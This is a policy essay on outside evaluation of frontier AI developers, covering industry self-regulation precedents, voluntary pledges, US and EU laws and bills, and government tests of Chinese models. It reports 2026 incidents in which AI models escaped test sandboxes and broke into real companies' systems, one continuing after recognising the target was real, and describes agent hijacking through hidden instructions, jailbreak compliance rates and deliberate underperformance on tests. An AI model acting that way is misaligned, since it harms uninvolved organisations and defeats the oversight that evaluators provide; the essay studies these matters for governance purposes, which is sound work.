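Responsible Care did protect the industry's share prices. Barnett and King found that after it began, an average accident had a negligible effect on other chemical companies' share prices. The improvement came from accidents at member companies, which hurt the rest of the industry less than before. Barnett and King think communication is the likely reason. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and helped get information out quickly after an accident. Investors worried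 less even though members were not cutting pollution any faster than other companies.

The programme eventually added what INPO had from the start. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of the later programme, independent certification became compulsory for members in 2005. King had by then concluded that successful programmes usually combine impartial checks with pressure from outside the industry, as he explains in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

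### What AI developers did after the pledges of 2023 and 2024

AI developers' first big joint pledge looked more like early Responsible Care than like INPO, because it had no penalties and nobody was assigned to check compliance. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including internal and external testing, protecting their models from theft, and public reporting. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

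In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

The first seven companies averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. The threshold model would predict this gap if later companies signed mainly because others had. But Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's existing business practices may have fitted the commitments better, and some companies in the second group hardly develop models at all. The order of signing also didn't reliably predict individual companies' scores. Inflection, a startup that signed in July, scored only 37 percent.

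Companies did best where the pledge matched their commercial interests. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had run adversarial tests covering every type of risk named in the pledge. They were also the only two that earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let its AI Safety Institute test their models. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, the files that a thief would need to copy a model, and the average on that commitment was 17 percent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but that is impossible, because none of the other five companies earned more than two of the three points.)

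A zero means Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish anything. The scores also don't show what the pledge changed, since nobody scored the same companies before they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what counts as keeping them and require companies to report publicly on what they have done, for example after six months.

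One part of the next pledge was easier to check because it called for a public document by a set date. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies initially promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by February 2025. By that month, METR's list included safety policies from at least eight companies. Outsiders could see which companies had missed the deadline, but not whether a company followed what it published.

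### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then got into Hugging Face's systems.

Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. It found three incidents, which Tarre (2026) described in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*. In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company. When it couldn't reach its target, it attacked a real company with a matching web address, stole credentials and got into a database. It carried on after recognising that the company was probably real. In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious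 software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application, realised its mistake and stopped.

Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by early August had noticed the intrusion. The public found out because OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident had prompted Anthropic to look. Meta reported an incident within days, and Anthropic reported a fourth case in September.

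These accidents complicate the argument for outside evaluation, because an outside evaluator was involved. Anthropic's tests were meant to have no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had worked on the test environments, left the connection open. More outside testing of dangerous abilities creates more chances for such mistakes. Anthropic responded by tightening its controls over outside test environments and starting talks with METR about an independent review.

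### Amodei's pledge and the White House Accord

In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Former colleagues repeated the warning, and there were loud calls for the American government to step in. On September 12, Amodei published the essay that committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, whether or not anyone else did. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), the evaluators would be free to publish their key findings, including what access they "received or didn't receive", without Anthropic's editorial control.

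Altman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, supported the proposal within hours. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption to act on safety.

On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the two-page document recommends for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

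1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

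The accord created no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Signing probably required them to change little, since they had already adopted several of the recommended practices, as Deutscher (2026) noted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.

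| | INPO | Responsible Care at first | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 26 utilities in 2011 | About 180 companies | Six companies |
| Competition between members | Limited by regulation | Ordinary | Intense |
| Who checks | INPO's teams, with staff from other utilities | Each company checks itself | An internal team and an external auditor or evaluator |
| After a bad result | Pressure on executives, dearer insurance, possible referral to the regulator | Offers of help; expulsion possible in theory | Report to the company's own board committee |

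The accord improves on the 2023 pledge and early Responsible Care by including an outside check, but it is much weaker than INPO when that check finds a problem. An INPO member with a poor grade had to answer to other utilities, its insurer and ultimately the regulator, whereas an AI developer with a poor report answers to its own board.

The first agreements came soon afterwards. Anthropic announced in October that METR's team had started work, and OpenAI signed with four evaluators in November. OpenAI presented its agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access. Mowshowitz took the omission as a sign that the company was backing away from that promise. A joint pledge can bring in companies that would not have acted alone, but it can also give a company that had promised more an easier standard to meet.

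### Why the rivals agreed

Imitation explains part of this sequence. Amodei committed only Anthropic, Altman said OpenAI would follow, and OpenAI's agreements came a month after METR's team started at Anthropic. Google, xAI and Nvidia also signed the accord, although the incidents Mascellino lists came from the other three signatories. If a follower wanted credit for joining while giving up less, we would expect narrower access like OpenAI's.

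A shared shock could also explain much of it. Anthropic and OpenAI had both just seen their models break into real systems, and both faced the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation. Altman's support came so quickly that he may already have been considering something similar. In the threshold model, an accident can persuade A and B to join independently, but an onlooker who saw B announce second would probably credit A's example.

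By the end of March, METR had completed its pilot with four companies and tested Anthropic's internal monitoring. Neither explanation accounts for this work, which came before the summer. The incidents and the pledge probably sped up a change that was already under way and turned private arrangements into public promises.

Developers may also have hoped to prevent regulation. Ough suggested that Amodei's proposal might last longer than earlier safety initiatives because it could keep legislators from intervening. The accord suited a president who had resisted calls for new safety rules. But Amodei's essay asked for government regulation, and Altman said he would welcome federal safety standards. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules based on arrangements it has already accepted. If developers acted mainly out of fear of stricter rules, they will have less reason to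 keep their evaluators once that threat recedes.

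## Laws, the threat of laws and government testing

Lawmakers can bring evaluators into a company in three ways. They can require an evaluation, leave the choice to the developer but require it to disclose whether outsiders tested its model, or merely threaten to legislate, in which case developers may invite evaluators in the hope of avoiding a law. As of December 2026, the European Union comes close to requiring evaluation, and California requires disclosure. US federal law requires neither, so at the federal level developers have mostly been responding to the threat of legislation.

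### Volunteering to avoid a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this kind of voluntary action in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, citizens campaign for a law only if it would be worth more to them than the campaign would cost them. Companies move first, and can voluntarily improve their behaviour enough that citizens don't campaign.

Suppose a law would be worth 100 to citizens and a successful campaign for it would use up 30 of that, leaving them with 70. If companies voluntarily provide a benefit of 75, the law would add only 25, so citizens don't campaign. They end up slightly better off than if they had campaigned and won. If the campaign would use up 60, companies need to provide only a little more than 40 to prevent it, so self-regulation is weaker when the public finds it harder to organise.

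Citizens also have to know how much a voluntary scheme is worth to them. If it appears to be worth 75 but is worth only 20, they give up a campaign that would have left them with 70. AI evaluations carry this risk whenever the public can't see how much access the evaluator had.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals in American states. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases more in states where membership was higher. The result fits the theory, but conservation groups can also put pressure on companies through lawsuits and bad publicity, so the threat of a new law may explain only part of the difference.

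A developer's decision depends on how much a voluntary scheme reduces the chance of a law. Suppose a law would cost the developer 100 and the scheme costs 20.

| Chance of a law without the scheme | Chance with the scheme | Expected cost without | Expected cost with | Worth volunteering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 50 | 20 + 20 = 40 | Yes, saves 10 |
| 10% | 5% | 10 | 20 + 5 = 25 | No, loses 15 |

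The scheme is worthwhile for a developer if it costs less than the law's cost multiplied by the reduction in the law's chance of passing. If that chance is only 10 percent, halving it removes just 5 percentage points, which is too little to justify the scheme. A developer that accepts evaluators only to avoid a law will therefore lose interest in them when lawmakers stop pursuing it.

These sums treat the whole industry as one company. Suppose instead that five developers each face the same law, and each one that joins the scheme lowers the chance of the law by 6 percentage points. If all five join, the chance falls from 50 to 20 percent and each saves 10, as before. But a developer deciding alone would pay 20 to reduce its own expected cost by 6, so each developer stays out and hopes the others will join.

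Lawmakers can change this by promising to drop the law only if every developer joins. Once four have joined, the fifth can cut the chance of a law from 50 to 20 percent by joining, so it would pay 20 to save an expected 30. But each developer has to trust the others to join, since joining wastes money if anyone stays out.

### Europe's code and its exceptions

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk to public health, safety or society. The act does not require an outside evaluator, but the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, does. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the act, or show this another way.

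In the code's safety and security chapter, signatories promise that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" will test their models in addition to their own staff. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the code's risk assessment.
- The developer looked for a qualified evaluator early enough but couldn't find one. The code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 working days. The developer then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

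The exception for a failed search is realistic, because METR and similar groups already struggle to meet demand. But it also excuses developers from evaluation when evaluators are scarce. After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers evaluation. Meta refused to sign. The act still applies to Meta, but Meta has not promised to comply by using outside evaluators.

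The duties on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models they released before the duties began. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act also allows the Commission's AI Office to test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if it can't otherwise tell whether a developer complies or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. A developer that refuses this access risks a fine, but it can legally refuse access to METR or Apollo Research.

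### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but its main duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they approach "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". When they release a new model, they must also report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

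A developer could comply with the reporting rule by stating that no outsiders were involved. Even this would be informative to customers. They can hold a developer's silence against it only if they notice the silence, and a required statement is easier to notice. But the law sets no standard format, so a developer can describe three days of testing in much the same terms as three months.

SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its own framework, so a promise of outside testing in that framework becomes legally binding. This discourages companies from breaking their promises but gives their lawyers a reason to keep them vague. Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

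California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring a yearly independent audit. CalMatters reported in October 2026 that California and dozens of countries want audits to be mandatory.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach, so it too asks large developers to explain their use of outside assessors but does not require a particular evaluation. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

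### The main bill before Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would combine disclosure with compulsory evaluation. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with five cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A developer's duties would depend on its size over the previous three years.

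| Developer | Threshold | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Report how far it used a third party to assess each new model |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework |
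| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed evaluator to assess continuously whether its framework and practices are adequate |

A developer could pass the yearly audit by following its framework, even if the framework was weak. In the continuous assessment, the licensed evaluator would have to judge whether the framework was good enough, which the bill defines as keeping a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. The assessment would also cover models that the developer uses only internally.

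In a voluntary evaluation, the developer controls most of the steps after the tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would lose much of that control:

1. The evaluator reports at least every six months and sends its report to the Department of Commerce and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the evaluator what it will do about any recommendations.
3. The evaluator has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
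4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department a summary that includes this opinion. It also publishes its own summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.
5. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

The developer could redact trade secrets and several other kinds of sensitive information, but it would have to describe and justify each redaction. The department could read the full report and review any redaction it considered too broad. These rules would be stronger than METR's and Apollo's current contracts, which let evaluators tell readers about a redaction but give them no official to appeal to.

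The bill is weaker when a problem isn't an emergency. A developer that denied access or missed a deadline could face a fine of up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no fine for ignoring a recommendation. It leaves the department to write rules on when developers must take corrective action. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a duty to fix deficiencies.

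The duty to hire a licensed evaluator might also start very late, because it would begin a year after the department licensed the first evaluator able to take on the work. Before granting a licence, the department would have to find that the applicant's methods were adequate to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a federal framework proposed by OpenAI for relying on audits and evaluation methods "that do not yet exist". The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem, since if no evaluator's methods were good enough, an honest official would license nobody and the duty would never begin.

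New York City's law on AI hiring tools shows another way that compulsory audits can fail. The law, passed in 2021, requires employers to have these tools audited for bias. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says the law's scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits from only 18. Employers could decide whether their software counted, so a missing audit did not prove that an employer had broken the law. The FRONTIER Act leaves developers less room to decide whether it covers them, because it sets thresholds for revenue, spending and computing power.

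### Why a developer might want a federal law

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, Rubio-Licht noted, citing Politico. The act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. A developer that expects several states to pass different and stricter laws might save money by accepting one federal law, even if it would prefer no law at all.

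This part of the bill has no expiry date. Mollenkamp reported that the broader draft lawmakers released in June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Obernolte's bill came out of that draft, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. If Congress passed the bill and the department licensed evaluators slowly, the largest developers could go years without a licensed assessment while states could not require their own assessments. The developers would still face the yearly audit, which would begin a year after the bill became law regardless of licensing.

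### The Senate on September 29

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed that the government test models itself. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce that could set technical standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). That would leave time for slower methods as well as automated tests.

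A July bill text from Warner (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by its abilities, whereas the FRONTIER Act uses computing power. Officials can check computing power before anyone tests the model, but a computing threshold could miss a dangerous model that took less computing to train. A definition based on abilities avoids this problem, but someone has to test the model to find out whether the law applies.

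On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent. A single objection defeats such a request (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, so the result is little evidence of how many senators supported the bill. Cruz argued that it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.

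Cruz was working on a separate bill with senators from both parties. Earlier in September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) identified OpenAI as the company most supportive of the talks in Cruz's committee. The talks had stalled by the morning of September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

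The heads of the AI companies signed the White House Accord on the same day. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, praised the industry's "statement of principles" but did not commit to any legislation. The accord said it might make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". This is consistent with voluntary action forestalling a law, but a law may not have been likely anyway, since the Senate talks had stalled before the companies signed and President Trump already opposed regulation. The accord could still have been a good deal for the companies, because it called for little they weren't already doing.

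The threat of legislation remained. On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, the Republican Josh Hawley published an op-ed calling for compulsory testing before release. Two weeks earlier, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Warner promised to keep trying, but expected Congress to be away until after the November elections.

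### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

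Licensing is one of the FRONTIER Act's main protections against lenient evaluators. Before licensing an evaluator, the Commerce Department would have to find that it is independent of the AI industry. The department could revoke the licence if models the evaluator had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky. Without a licence requirement, a developer might satisfy the law by hiring an evaluator that nobody else trusts. But evaluations could also start sooner without one, and an administration opposed to regulation couldn't prevent them by refusing to license anyone.

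The rule on blocking models in Anthropic's draft would matter more in an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment, and courts could generally review the order only after it became final. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge before it could block a model. This would protect developers from an official who acts on weak evidence or for political reasons, but the model could remain in use while the court considers the case.

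### What governments test by agreement

While lawmakers argued about compulsory testing, government institutes tested models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute, now called CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026. CAISI focuses on threats to national security, such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. The British institute has written partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It tests for the same dangers and examines safeguards and whether models act against their developers' intentions.

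Neither institute's results are binding. The British institute is not a regulator, and CAISI has no power to stop a release. Shortly before June's draft bill, Trump signed an executive order to have federal agencies review new frontier models, but the reviews are voluntary too, according to Mollenkamp.

Developers have nevertheless acted on some of the findings. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could take control of the computer it was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But a quick repair that protects customers is easy for a company to accept, so this case is weak evidence of what a company would do if an institute recommended a long delay.

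### Whether government testing replaces private evaluation

Governments can do some tests that private evaluators can't. To judge a model's knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, an evaluator needs classified information. Anthropic has therefore worked on such tests with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons. A government institute also doesn't depend on developers' fees.

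A government institute can't publish the details of a classified test, which makes the test less useful to the public. The institute's priorities can also change with the government. A government that wants its country's companies to win an international race might not want to publicise their failures. Private evaluators have conflicts of interest too, but they can study dangers the current government considers unimportant, and publish what they find if their contracts allow it.

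There is little sign so far that government testing has driven out private evaluators. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the longest-running testing agreements with the American government, were both using private evaluators alongside government institutes. They may be more open to outsiders in general, but the agreements evidently didn't stop them from using private evaluators.

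A compulsory government test could displace voluntary evaluations. The same engineers answer every evaluator's questions in the weeks before a launch, and a developer would naturally put the legally required test first. If Warner's bill passed, a developer might decide that 45 days with a government board was enough and stop inviting anyone else. The FRONTIER Act makes this less likely for the largest developers, because private evaluators would do the compulsory testing under government supervision.

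## Testing developers who do not take part

A developer can refuse to work with evaluators, but it can't easily stop them from testing a model it has released. Such tests are most useful when the developer publishes few safety results of its own. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested others privately.

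### What an uninvited evaluator can reach

The easiest models to test are those with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained model. An evaluator can run such a model on its own computers, where the developer can't see the questions or close the account. The evaluator can also retrain the model and examine its internal computations. Outsiders can therefore study the inner workings of DeepSeek's open models without asking the company.

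To test a closed model, an uninvited evaluator has to pay for access like any other customer. It then gets the model with the developer's filters switched on, so it can test the filters but may underestimate what the model could do without them. The developer may also keep the evaluator's questions. Even with open models, METR often relies on an outside company to host them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the host must be stable and retain no data, because many of METR's tasks are private.

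Neither kind of access covers unreleased models, and downloaded weights don't usually come with the training data. An uninvited evaluator also can't see how the developer's staff use a model or respond to warnings about it, so that information mostly has to come from employees. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR recommended much stronger protection for whistleblowers.

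### METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen

METR published its three reports on Chinese models in the first half of 2025. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) tested V3 on 83 tasks, including cyberattacks, AI research and self-replication. The model had a 50 percent chance of success on tasks that took human experts about 30 minutes. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) tested R1 on 76 tasks and placed it roughly level with the leading models of September 2024.

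In June, METR tested six DeepSeek and Qwen models through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to hosted models. Each model made eight attempts at each of 131 tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50 percent chance of completing. The time horizons ranged from about 2 minutes for Qwen2-72B to 31 minutes for DeepSeek's R1-0528, although the plausible range for R1-0528 was 13 to 64 minutes. OpenAI's o3, released about six weeks before R1-0528, had a time horizon of 92 minutes.

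METR's estimates are rough. It spent about one workday per model finding a setup that brought out the model's abilities, less than it had spent on some earlier models. It estimated 18 minutes for DeepSeek-V3 in June and about 30 in February, when it used a different set of tasks. METR also warned that its tests could not reliably detect a model that was underperforming on purpose.

METR added a time horizon for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in November 2025. But by November 2026 METR had listed no further full reports on developers that did not take part. It says it can't promise to cover every notable model.

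### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has done more of this work. It published five reports on Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, the last with UK AISI.

| Models | Published | Main result on ability | Main result on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than V3.1 | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests; American models answered 8 percent |
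| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Not reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the leading American models | Not reported |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused to build an attack when given it as a technical task |
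| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average; the best American models reached 28.5 | Did not stop it from attempting the hacking tasks |

The first report, on DeepSeek, also covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. CAISI found that agents running R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

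CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the clearest account of its method. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. To check its setup, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. Z.ai had published no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. Anyone who downloads the weights can also remove the model's safeguards, so misuse could be easier than these tests suggest.

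Independent tests can also correct a developer's claims. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The model did worse on several tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including some with non-public questions. DeepSeek may have picked tests that suited its model, or the model may have seen similar questions in training.

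UK AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 a week after the model came out and four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Speed matters because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that the model's hosting setup limited which tests the institutes could run, but does not say whether Moonshot helped. K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a network with no active defenders in one of ten attempts.

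The findings had little visible effect on the developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai do not appear to have replied to them publicly. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot released K3's weights after the test. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well, and none of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried on it succeeded. But CAISI had published no test of an earlier Z.ai model, so nobody can tell whether CAISI's criticism of DeepSeek influenced Z.ai.

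In September 2026, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, the next model from its rival Z.ai, on 100 hacking tasks that involved taking control of a program, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. GLM-5.2 had never succeeded, but GLM-5.3 fully succeeded in 4 percent of trials, compared with 6 percent for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview.

### Whether a government can test foreign rivals fairly

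When CAISI published its first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates". Hartford, who makes AI models without safeguards, called the report a "political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford objected that outsiders could not reproduce CAISI's private tests, and that the report blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and a downloaded copy, which does not. Hartford also complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models. That is only partly right, because CAISI included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss but not Meta's Llama or Mistral's models.

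CAISI's later work answers some of this criticism. It chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it reported that the model was cheaper to use than a comparable American one on five of seven tests. It estimated an eight-month gap, which is close to the finding by Epoch AI, a research group, that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Whether the gap is widening is more disputed. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's graph shows a widening gap, while Artificial Analysis' index shows a fairly steady one.

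A government can mislead through its choice of what to test and when to publish, even if every measurement is accurate. President Trump's AI Action Plan specifically directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. Officials can also hold results back. The former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated.

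The same article recommends more joint tests with allies, so that China would find it harder to dismiss the results as American protectionism. Involving a second government makes it harder to suppress or distort a finding, but Chinese developers may not regard a close American ally as neutral. An evaluator that isn't part of any government, such as METR, avoids that problem.

China's own tests put less pressure on individual developers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. But most of the results it reports are anonymous, according to the newsletter ChinAI, and a company can't lose customers over an anonymous result.

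### How crash tests changed cars

The closest precedent for uninvited testing is crash testing by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit funded by car insurers. The institute buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes the ratings, so a manufacturer cannot opt out by refusing to cooperate.

In August 2012 IIHS introduced the small-overlap test, which resembles a crash into a tree or pole. The outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Many cars that did well in older tests did badly in this one, because the barrier missed the main structures that absorb a crash. Of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, IIHS rated two good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor.

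Manufacturers responded by strengthening the front structure and the cabin. Toyota's Camry, one of America's best-selling cars, got a poor rating in December 2012. *Consumer Reports* stopped recommending it in October 2013 because of that rating. Toyota modified the car, and IIHS rated it acceptable in December 2013. The 2015 model earned a good rating.

Some manufacturers improved only the side that IIHS tested. In 2016 IIHS tried the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating. It began rating the passenger side the following year. The original test still seems to have measured something that matters on the road, since IIHS later estimated that drivers of cars rated good were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than those in cars rated poor.

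### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) could test cars without manufacturers' consent because anyone can buy a car. Anyone can also use a released AI model, and a downloaded model is even easier to study than a car because the evaluator can copy it and test it thousands of times. Without a developer's consent, however, evaluators cannot test the unreleased models it uses internally, which have no real equivalent among cars.

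IIHS could also test every car in the same way. AI tests are less standardised, and small choices can change the scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores, for example, were 5 to 10 percent lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Open weights at least stay the same between tests, while a developer can change a hosted model at any time. A better score also may not mean that a model is safer. A stronger car frame protects the driver in real crashes, but a model that has learned to refuse the test's questions may still answer similar ones.

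Finally, the ratings mattered to buyers, who would be inside the car in a crash, and to insurers, who would pay for the injuries. This condition holds least well for AI, because much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025, although the models were easy to jailbreak. Large cloud companies could demand better safeguards before hosting a model, but few seem to check. According to Just Security's article, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model. Microsoft now tells customers in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly.

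### Accounts, contracts and legal protection

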